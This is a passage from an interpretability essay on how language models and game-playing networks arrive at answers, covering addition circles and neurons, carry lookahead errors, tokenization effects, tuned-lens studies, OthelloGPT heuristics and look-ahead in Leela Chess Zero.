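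The experiments with months favour rotation on this point. Questions such as "twenty months after October" are surely much rarer in text than 10 + 20, yet the model often computes the sum, here 30, with the same neurons it uses for ordinary addition. A bag of rules could also transfer in this way if other tasks first converted their inputs into numbers, but the rules would then function as a general adding procedure, and the two explanations would hardly differ.

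One result from GPT-J is weaker evidence. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers, it also worked for the other 20%. This shows that the number vectors follow a regular pattern, but all these numbers were in GPT-J's training data. A strict test would need sums that were not in that data, but pre-training text probably contains nearly every two-digit sum. Researchers can choose which sums to leave out when they train small networks from scratch.

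Adding by rotation is not as general as column addition. The number vectors in GPT-J change abruptly at 100, and circles with periods of up to 100 can't by themselves separate numbers that are 100 apart. Even within its range, Llama's method is not a full solution, because the model gets about one addition in twenty wrong.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* goes furthest towards reconciling the two views, because it connects the circles to individual neurons. The 28 neurons work in parallel in one layer. Each supplies partial information about the answer, and the network adds up their outputs, as in a bag of heuristics. Unlike the heuristics in the original bag, these neurons are organised by period, which lets a handful of them cover every remainder. For additions of numbers up to 100 in Llama-3.1-8B, I would call this a general method carried out by partial rules. That description may not extend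 to multiplication and division, which the helix explained less well in GPT-J. The separate rules found by Nikankin and colleagues remain the more detailed account of those operations.

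## Errors left when the clues do not settle the answer

Different methods of addition can all give 95 for 36 + 59, but they should produce different errors. If the last digit is right but the size estimate is too low, the answer is 85. If the size is right but a remainder is wrong, the answer is something like 94 or 97. The column method also gives 85 when the carry is lost, so one wrong answer rarely identifies the method. Researchers can learn more from the pattern over thousands of wrong answers, which they can collect even from models whose weights are secret.

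### Writing the first digit before the carry

A model that writes one digit at a time from left to right needs the carry from the tens column before it can write the first digit of 147 + 255 = 402. The hundreds digits, 1 and 2, add up to 3, so the first digit is 3 without a carry and 4 with one. In longer numbers, a run of columns that each sum to 9 can pass a carry from the last digit to the first.

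Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, and c the largest carry that could reach that column from further right. The carry out of it is then one of two values:

⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + c) / 10⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the two values agree, the carry is settled. If they differ, the rule picks one at random. With two numbers, c is 1:

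| Sum | Tens digits | Possible carry | First digit by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 = 440 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 1 | 4 |
| 147 + 252 = 399 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 |

The last two sums have the same hundreds and tens digits, so only the units can separate them.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9. With random digits, the rule therefore settles the carry 90% of the time and leaves it to a guess otherwise, so the result is right 95% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues give 97.4% because they count all 19 possible digit sums as equally likely, although 9 is the most common sum and 0 and 18 each come from a single pair.

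They tested the rule on 100 three-digit additions of each kind, with two sizes of Gemma 2 and with Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. All three write single digits. The first digit was right this often:

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
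| carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| tens sum to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 94% | 68% |
| tens sum to 9, units don't carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 80% | 75% |

The errors occur where the rule predicts, but there are fewer of them. A model with no information about the units should average 50% over the last two rows, because any bias towards a carry raises accuracy in one row and lowers it in the other. The actual averages are 74%, 87% and 71.5%. On ordinary random sums, Gemma 2 9B got the first digit right 98.8% of the time, above the rule's limit by either way of counting. So the units have some influence on the first digit, especially in the larger Gemma.

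Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' internal state just before the first digit of the answer. The probes recovered the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24%, compared with 10% for guessing. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models disregard the units at this point. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model only needs to represent whether the units carry, and it could do that without representing the units digit of the answer.

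An intervention gives better evidence for the lookahead. While Gemma 2 9B computed 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activations of its tens neurons with those from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens do carry. Across 200 such swaps, the probability of the original first digit (here 5) fell by 49.6 percentage points and that of the next digit up (here 6) rose by 48.8, so the tens neurons evidently supply much of the information about the carry.

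A wrong first digit also affects the later digits, which seem to compensate by bringing the whole number close to the correct answer. For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that has started with 3 tends to finish with 391, although 301 would have the other two digits right. For 256 + 142 = 398, a model that has started with 4 tends to finish with 400.

### More numbers in the sum

With three numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 2, and with four numbers up to 3, so more column sums leave the carry to the next column uncertain. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry to the hundreds is 2 or 3 depending on the units, and the first digit of the answer could be 8 or 9.

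For random digits, the last digit of a column's sum is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. With two numbers, the carry is undetermined only when that digit is 9. With three numbers, it is undetermined for 8 and 9, and with four, for 7, 8 and 9. In general, with k numbers, the carry is undetermined in (k − 1)/10 of cases, up to k = 10.

Baeumel and colleagues gave the models sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers. They calculated that the rule should get the first digit right 87.8% of the time with four numbers and 55.5% with ten. The accuracy of Mistral and Gemma 2 fell roughly as predicted, but was lower than predicted for the longest sums.

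But seeing only one column ahead doesn't have to make accuracy that low. Suppose the tens of four numbers add up to 17. The units would have to add up to at least 30 to change the carry into the hundreds, which happens for only 2% of random digits. A predictor that saw nothing beyond the tens but knew these frequencies would get that carry right about 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the coin toss. Training on log-loss rewards the better guess, so limited lookahead can't be the only reason the models do so badly. They may have seen too few long sums to learn the frequencies, or may get the column sums wrong. Baeumel and colleagues suspect a lack of training examples for the longest sums.

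### Carries that are nearly due

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, replace the coin toss with a noisy estimate. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the digit sums of the columns to the right, starting with the nearest. They define the carry potential as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the first digit of 147 + 293, Φ is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, which is far from any whole number. For 147 + 252 it is 0.99, and for 147 + 255 it is 1.02. In their account, the model estimates Φ with some random error and rounds the estimate down. If the error has a standard deviation of, say, 0.05, the model gets the carry wrong in 42% of cases like 147 + 252 and 34% of cases like 147 + 255, but practically never for 147 + 293.

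Mistral and Gemma 2 may do better than chance because the units digit has some effect. That effect is only a tenth as large as the tens digit's, and noise often hides it.

Wen and colleagues tested the idea in Qwen3-4B, which also writes numbers one digit at a time, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number and were rare in between. In the last layer, the model's internal states for a given column sum lay along a path, and their position on it tracked Φ. The column sum leaves a few neighbouring digits possible, and an estimate of the digits further right determines which one the model writes. This process looks much like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, repeated for each digit, although no one has traced the same features in Qwen.

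When Qwen wrote a wrong digit, Wen and colleagues could read both that digit and the correct one from the same internal state. Sun and colleagues had found much the same in Gemma 2. They also used their probes to decide when to ask the model again, which raised its accuracy and rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Much larger models make the same kind of mistake on long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. They call a mistake a close carry error if the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Φ is between 0.9 and 1.1 in these columns. About a fifth of all columns fall in this range, but most of the errors made by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were close carry errors.

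If each close carry fails independently with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 1%, a sum with 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, would be right 86% of the time. Bie and colleagues checked this by counting how many close carries a model got right before its first mistake. The counts often followed the formula, most closely for Google's Gemma 3 27B, though several models were more reliable at the last close carry than the formula predicts. The prompt restricted only what the models wrote, so some may have worked through steps without showing them. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a single forward pass than those for Qwen and Gemma 2.

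### Wrong by exactly 10 or 200

Llama 3 8B, which writes all the digits of a three-digit sum at once, still makes mistakes when it adds many numbers. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and often it wasn't the last one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a wrong answer such as 633 or 823 is more likely than 831 or 834.

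Levy and Geva use this as evidence against an idea from *Arithmetic with Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2023). Maltoni and Ferrara trained a small model on binary sums and products and concluded that it converts its inputs to values, calculates with those, and converts the result back. Noise in such values should produce a bell curve of errors around the right answer, with 834 more common than 823.

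Comparisons of two numbers gave a similar result. Llama 3 8B had to say which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when that was the units digit, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. This is not the pattern one would expect if the model compared noisy values, because 171 and 172 would then be much harder to tell apart than 171 and 271.

Levy and Geva trained probes that read each digit of a number inside the model as a position on a circle of ten. Together the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time, while a probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. They then moved one digit halfway round its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The model's output changed to exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. The digit circles clearly affect the output, but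 other representations of the number probably do too.

If a model combines a correct last digit with a faulty estimate of the answer's size, any error in its answer will be a multiple of 10. For example, if the correct sum is 833 and the estimate is between 5 and 15 too low, the nearest number ending in 3 is 823. But column addition also gives 823 if the model carries 1 instead of 2 from the units, which add up to 23, so this error fits both explanations.

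The answer 633 is much harder to explain that way. The estimate would have to be about 200 too low, and even then 623 or 643 would be about as likely as 633. Errors that cluster at exact multiples of 100 require a mechanism that preserves the tens digit as well. This could be separate groups of neurons for each digit, or a circle with period 100, which preserves the 33 while some other clue determines the hundreds digit. The error pattern therefore doesn't show whether the model uses digit groups or circles. The slightly weaker total support for the right answer that Nikankin and colleagues found on failed prompts doesn't show this either.

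A faulty size estimate also can't produce 831 or 834, which end in the wrong digit. These errors are less common in Llama 3 8B, but they must have a different cause, such as a wrong remainder. The two-route account came from two-digit sums in Haiku, so its failure here limits how far it extends but doesn't refute it.

### First and last digits of products

In multiplication, the last digit should be easy. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, it depends only on 2 × 2. The first digit can depend on every digit of both numbers. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found the opposite order of difficulty in Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models, which are all several generations old by now. They ran each model many times with random parts switched off and took the share of runs that gave a digit as the model's confidence in it. For products of two five-digit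 numbers, the average confidence in the correct digit was:

| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with the earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models round the inputs. Rounding to 600 × 400, for example, gives 240,000, which has the right first digit and takes only one small multiplication. They didn't look inside the models to check this, and each average covers only ten problems. Rounding would also fail when the product is close to a value where the first digit changes.

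Supplying the earlier digits helps the models predict the last digit, even though it doesn't depend on them. Gambardella and colleagues think the models may detect that they have already made a mistake and then continue with more mistakes. Part of the reason may simply be that the models often had the answer's length wrong. For 592 × 392, their most common output in place of the sixth digit was the end of the answer.

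Newer small models also tend to get the size of a product about right. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) reports results for five of them on 16,991 products, which the models had to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average.

When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the right parity (even or odd) in 92.7% of cases, whereas a random wrong digit would in four cases out of nine, or 44.4%. The rate was about 69% in two other Qwen models, but Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B were at chance. The latter two got fewer than 30% of the products right, so their tens digits may have been closer to guesses.

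Bolton and colleagues infer that Qwen tracks parity more reliably than exact digits. But the parity of the tens digit is not the parity of the number. For 47 × 38 = 1,786, the wrong answers 1,766 and 1,776 are both even, but only 1,766 has an even tens digit, as the correct answer does. If the last digit is right, errors that preserve the tens digit's parity are multiples of 20. Representing numbers on a circle with period 20 would produce such errors, and one group of addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B has that period. It is unknown whether Qwen has anything similar, because Bolton and colleagues studied only its answers.

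The noisy carry estimate doesn't transfer to products. When fitted to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit multiplication, it did worse than a flat line. One reason may be that carries in multiplication are larger and more varied. They reach 17 in 99 × 99, whereas adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1. Still, in the two highest columns, which only the largest products reach, 64% and 85% of wrong digits were off by one. A faulty carry or a slightly wrong estimate of the product's size would produce such errors.

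Bolton and colleagues, Bie and colleagues, and Levy and Geva all counted the answers that models gave over many problems, which doesn't show how a model divides its probability among the candidates for one problem. The counts could look alike whether a model gave 823 a probability of 40% every time or was certain of it in a few cases, but only the first would mean that the model had stopped narrowing before it reached one answer.

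### Where the tokens break

Llama 3 8B got the first digit right at least 99% of the time on the five kinds of three-digit sum that Baeumel and colleagues used, where no carry crosses from one token to another. They also tested it on six-digit numbers, which it writes as two three-digit tokens, so that it had to look ahead for carries from the second token. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, for example, the last digit of the first token depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it was 79% without carries, 67% when the hundreds carried directly, and 48% when the carry came from the tens. Carries explain only part of this larger model's difficulty with six-digit sums, since it also made many errors on sums without them.

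Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, had found the same weakness in GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers from the left into tokens of up to three digits, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, makes them split from the right instead. This raised accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8% in GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% in GPT-4. In a larger test with commas, GPT-3.5 got only 25 of 1,300 sums wrong, and 24 of those were off-by-one errors, nearly all in the last digit of a token.

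Without commas, the model got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer was longer than both inputs. In the others, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. This is probably because of how the numbers are split into tokens. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the first groups add up to 830 + 352 = 1182. The answer's first token has room only for 118, so the next digit moves into the following token, and the groups of the inputs and the answer no longer line up. A lost carry wouldn't explain the errors, because the fourth digit was wrong by widely varying amounts.

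Bie and colleagues found a related error in newer models, which sometimes add one number as if it had been shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, the answer might begin like the sum of 5,555,550 and 123,456, which is 5,679,006. The shift was usually three digits in Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, and one digit in Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which split numbers into single digits. OpenAI's GPT-5 also groups digits in threes, and it was more accurate when the length of the inputs was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group. The models that use single-digit tokens tended to make more shifts overall.

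## Narrowing the candidates in tasks other than arithmetic

When GPT-2-XL and GPT-NeoX-20B add two numbers, the approximate size of the sum can be read from earlier layers than its exact value. Similarly, in ordinary text, the top candidate for the next token in the first layers is usually a very common one such as "the", and later layers replace it with a word that fits the passage.

### Early guesses and later revisions

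Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) measured this progression in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* with the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. Instead of decoding a middle layer's vector h as it stands, the tuned lens first translates it into the format of the last layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, trained to bring the layer's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones.

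The researchers gave four models passages from Wikipedia that broke off at random points. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of that text. In Pythia-6.9B, one of those ten ranked first after the first layer for more than 75% of the passages, but only about a third of the final predictions were among the ten. Later layers replaced about 80% of the common tokens that ranked first early on, and nearly all of the rare ones.

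Gupta and colleagues call the early choices statistical guesses, which the model makes before attention has gathered the context. Such guesses make sense under log-loss, because without context the loss is lowest when each token's probability equals its overall frequency. But the same reasoning applies to the lens, which is trained to match the final output. If a layer contains little relevant information, it can learn to favour common tokens. The researchers trained a version of the lens that updated far less often on the most common token, and that token still dominated the early layers. This rules out one source of bias, but it is still safer to conclude that the early layers contain little information about the next word than that the model first predicts "the" and later replaces it.

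Grammatical words become the top-ranked candidate in earlier layers than other words do. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top around layer 5 of 32 in both Pythia and Llama 3 8B, while nouns and verbs did not rank top until about layer 20. Part of this difference is automatic, because a layer that always ranks "the" first will match the final prediction whenever that prediction is "the".

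Names of several tokens, such as "New York City", need a different explanation. In Pythia's correct three-token answers, the first token became the top candidate around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is part of the text, few continuations are plausible, so the model has much less narrowing left to do.

These results are correlations, because the lens reads the network without changing it. For questions with a fixed set of answers, Gupta and colleagues also intervened. Each prompt began with four solved examples. When Pythia answered multiple-choice exam questions, the letters A to D rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the ranking among them kept changing in the second half. A model that only narrowed the answer to four equally likely letters would still have 2 bits of uncertainty and would get one question in four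 right on average. When Pythia judged whether a text was positive or negative, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer.

For the intervention, the researchers took the vector at the last token from a run on a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer in a run on an exam question. When they inserted it in an early layer, Pythia still answered with a letter. When they inserted it after a transition in the middle of the network, Pythia answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The layer of this transition matched the one the tuned lens had indicated.

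The swap is good evidence that the set of possible answers is settled by the middle of the network, but weaker evidence that the model chooses among them later. Gupta and colleagues counted how often the model output either of the two sentiment words, which it would also do if the inserted vector already contained a finished choice. Separating the two steps would require checking at which layer the output starts to match the correct answer to the sentiment question.

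### Half the outcomes ruled out by parity

In a task about shuffled objects, some networks rule out exactly half of the possible outcomes first and then work out the rest. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and three actions follow:

1. Swap the first two objects, which gives BAC.
2. Move the first object to the end, which gives ACB.
3. Swap the first and third objects, which gives BCA.

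Three objects have six possible orders. An order is even if it takes an even number of swaps to reach it from ABC, and odd otherwise. Steps 1 and 3 are single swaps, and step 2 amounts to two swaps, so the total is four and the final order must be even. This leaves ABC, CAB and BCA. If all six orders were equally likely at the start, knowing the parity lowers the log-loss from 2.58 bits to 1.58.

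A second piece of information is needed to choose among the three. One way to divide it up is to group the orders into pairs that differ only by a swap of the first two objects:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | ABC | CAB | BCA |
| Odd | BAC | ACB | CBA |

Parity gives the row and the pair gives the column, so "even" and "pair 3" together leave only BCA. Knowing one clue doesn't help determine the other, much as knowing the last digit of a sum barely helps determine its size.

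Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on such shuffles, with three or five objects and sequences of 100 actions. The models had to give the order after every action. Some of them learned to compute parity in the early layers and the rest by combining actions in a tree. In such a tree, one layer combines neighbouring actions and the next combines the resulting pairs. The length of the combined stretch doubles each time, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions. This works because the grouping makes no difference:

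((a₀a₁)a₂)a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

Other models used the tree to compute the whole order, without a separate parity step. Sometimes two training runs led to different methods even though they differed only in the order of the training data. The researchers found no sign that any model applied the actions one at a time from left to right.

Probes on the three-object task showed the halfway stage in the models that computed parity. After about the second layer, the probe gave the correct order a probability of one third, as expected if it could only distinguish even orders from odd ones. Near the end of the network, the representations of the six orders formed a triangular prism, with parity along one axis and the three pairs at the corners of the triangle. Which orders were paired varied between trained models.

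Li and colleagues also had causal evidence. They changed the first action in a sequence, which changed the final order, and then restored the original activations for the earlier part of the sequence at a single layer. In the models that computed parity, restoring them at a middle layer moved the output towards the original answer but left it with the wrong parity. Evidently, parity had reached the last token by then, but the rest of the information had not. The two kinds of model no longer differed in this way when the two sequences had the same parity.

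The researchers describe these patterns as necessary but not sufficient for the methods they propose, so the real computation may be messier. In models with the parity step, the part that determines the pair seems fragile. On sequences longer than those in training, these models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong. Models without the parity step generally did better on long sequences.

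As with random bits, parity doesn't help until every action has been counted. With five objects it also narrows the answer less, since it reduces the 120 possible orders to 60, which leaves 5.9 of the original 6.9 bits of uncertainty. The models learned parity because the researchers trained them on this task, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary language model would use it to follow a story about moving objects.

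### Local rules for a board game

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained to predict the next move in games made of random legal moves. Because the next move is random, the model minimises log-loss by giving every legal move the same probability and illegal moves none.

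Earlier researchers had shown that linear probes can read from OthelloGPT's sixth layer whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they edited the residual stream to change that reading, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The network therefore uses its representation of the board, but these experiments didn't explain how it computes that representation from a list of moves.

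*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, proposes that the model relies on many local rules. The researchers traced one of these rules to the first two layers. If the move is A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, the rule shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". The rule sometimes fires when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then correct the error. The probes' readings of individual squares also rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if the model combined rules that are often but not always right.

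Other clues narrow down the moves without determining them. Throughout the network, illegal squares next to an occupied square tend to have higher logits than other illegal squares, since a legal move always has an occupied neighbour. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners and edges can't be legal in the first few moves but often are towards the end.

The rules for particular moves are more precise. The researchers counted 1,036 board patterns that can make a move legal, about 15 to 18 for each square. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that respond to groups of patterns for a single move covered 75% of the patterns almost perfectly. Setting such neurons in layers 3 to 6 to zero lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. In the last layer, the same intervention raised the move's probability by 15% on average,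 so those neurons normally lower it. The researchers suggest that these last-layer neurons help even out the probabilities of the legal moves.

The interventions support the claim that individual neurons promote or suppress particular moves, although an effect of 1.5% is small. There is less evidence that the network computes the whole board with heuristics. That claim depends largely on one traced rule and the pattern of the probes' readings, and the researchers say they can't rule out that OthelloGPT also learned a compact algorithm.

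A reader's comment on the post questions whether a compact algorithm was available to the network. To work out which discs a move flips, the network needs the board before that move, which depends on all the earlier flips. But it finishes representing each board only in its later layers, and the early layers can't use that result when they process the next move. The networks that track shuffles can avoid this problem because any sequence of swaps on three objects amounts to one of only six reorderings. A series of Othello moves has no equally short summary, because the effects of the moves depend on the board. The bag of rules may therefore result as much from the limits of a single forward pass as from a tendency of training to produce such rules.

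### Rival diagnoses and separate letters

In arithmetic and Othello, the clues favour possible outputs. They can also favour possible intermediate conclusions, as Lindsey and colleagues found when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a medical question. The patient is 30 weeks pregnant and has pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which one other symptom to check for, Haiku answered "visual disturbances".

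In the attribution graph, features for the symptoms together activate features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can disturb vision. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders are also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku instead generated a question about decreased appetite, a symptom that fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

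The intervention shows that pre-eclampsia, which the prompt never mentions, influenced the answer. The graph is the evidence that rival diagnoses were active together, though the new answer makes that more credible. This single case doesn't show how reliably the model weighs symptoms.

When a model completes an acronym, each word in the name supplies one letter. Ameisen and colleagues used the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with DAG. The organisation is invented, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the abbreviation. DAG is a single token, so the model has to choose all three letters at once. In the graph, "Digital" leads to features that promote tokens beginning with D, "Analytics" to features for an A in the next place, and "Group" to features for a final G. Many tokens fit one of these letters, but DAG gets support from all three words.

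The letters contribute in parallel, so the model doesn't have to determine the D before the A. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features, which mostly affected the later groups as predicted. As in their addition experiments, the effects on directly connected features are only weak evidence for the graph.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Some questions seem to need one definite intermediate result. A person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital. Haiku could skip the first step if Dallas and Austin often appear together in its training text.

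Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed Haiku's answer to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. If it had relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin, changing the state in the middle of the computation would have made no difference. Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for places that aren't American states. When they used those for China, for example, the model answered Beijing.

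The second step still looks like candidate narrowing. The word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals, the "Texas" features promote things connected with Texas, and Austin fits both. These two influences can be weakened separately. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left the general features for capitals mostly intact, while suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. The graph also contains a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which operates alongside the two-step route.

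### Looking ahead in chess

A chess player can choose a move by general rules, such as protecting the king, or by working out what would happen next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for the second method in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, but the paper studies only the network, a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token and chooses a move in one forward pass.

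They collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because of that checkmate, its internal representation of h4 should affect the choice, even though the rook has not moved there yet.

The researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice of move, then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original run. At layer 10, doing this for the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55.

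One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the later square back to the square of the immediate move. Blocking only that connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's 4,095 other connections together. A probe could also predict the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The probe alone would show only a correlation, but the interventions point to the same squares.

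Jenner and colleagues studied difficult positions that Leela solved, so they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. They also tested only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak and the effects varied greatly between types of puzzle. In 609 puzzles with alternative lines, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made Leela choose the other. Looking ahead can therefore involve several candidates, as Haiku's diagnosis did.

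Leela can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela and found chess puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and, using much the same criteria, 23,601 that Leela solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move.

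The network still showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Blocking the connection in layer 12 again made the correct move less likely, and probes predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution in the last layers. When they shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

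The shift probably does more than remove an override. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the shift also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before, but failed 129 that it had previously got right. The shift seems to make Leela play more boldly in general, which helps because so many puzzles call for a sacrifice. Still, shifts in random directions helped much less, so the preference for safety is a plausible cause.

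In the logit formula, look-ahead contributes to the sum, but other contributions can outweigh it. A preference for safe moves may lower the loss on the games in Leela's training data but still make Leela choose the wrong move in the rare position where a sacrifice wins. Leela isn't trained to make this mistake. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, and on the forgotten puzzles it put 93% of the weight on the correct move.

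Leela also doesn't sharpen its choice steadily from layer to layer. The entropy of its move probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, stayed roughly constant while the ranking of the moves changed. In middle layers, the lens showed captures and checks near the top, before the final move replaced them. Leela's playing strength rose quickly in the early layers, then levelled off, and more than half of the total gain came in the last three layers. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to the distinct phases that Lad and colleagues found in language models.

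### True or false

A logic problem with two possible answers leaves only 1 bit to determine, and the difficulty is in the steps that lead to the answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not" and the correct answer is True. The problems covered 11 rules of logic, and some required an extra intermediate result. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

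The researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time. This did the most damage in early layers for the facts about A and B, in middle layers for the formula, and in late layers for the final question. They found the same order in all four models and when the formula came before the facts, so the order doesn't simply follow that of the text.

They then took pairs of prompts with opposite answers and copied activations from one run into the other. In Qwen3-8B, the token that mattered most in early layers was the truth value of a fact. In middle layers it was the end of the formula, and in late layers the end of the question. When the formula came before the facts, its end couldn't play this role, because the model processes text from left to right and had not yet reached the facts.

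Both experiments are interventions, so they show that the information at those places affects the answer. They give less evidence about what each stage computes. In the example, "B is False" is enough to make C true, whatever A is. A network that evaluates the whole formula and one that responds to a single false fact could both pass information from the facts to the formula and then to the question. Chen and colleagues interpret the stages as a structured process, which fits the data, but each stage could use a set of heuristics.

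They also analysed only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. These made up 75% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B, with the facts first, but only 38% for Llama-3.1-8B and 35% for Mistral-7B. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so many of the pairs for the two weaker models may include lucky guesses.

A model can also represent a relevant condition and fail to use it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studied questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Probes on the models' activations could detect whether a prompt contained such a hidden condition with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88% in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

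The researchers then inserted activations from a prompt that stated the condition explicitly. In Qwen3-14B, this changed the log-odds of the right answer against the tempting one by 6.4 nats. In GPT-OSS-20B, the change was only −0.07 nats, though the model may still use the condition elsewhere, since the researchers replaced only the last token's vector in one layer. Judged by the probes alone, the two models would have seemed much alike.

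## Why training finds partial clues first, and when it finds a full method

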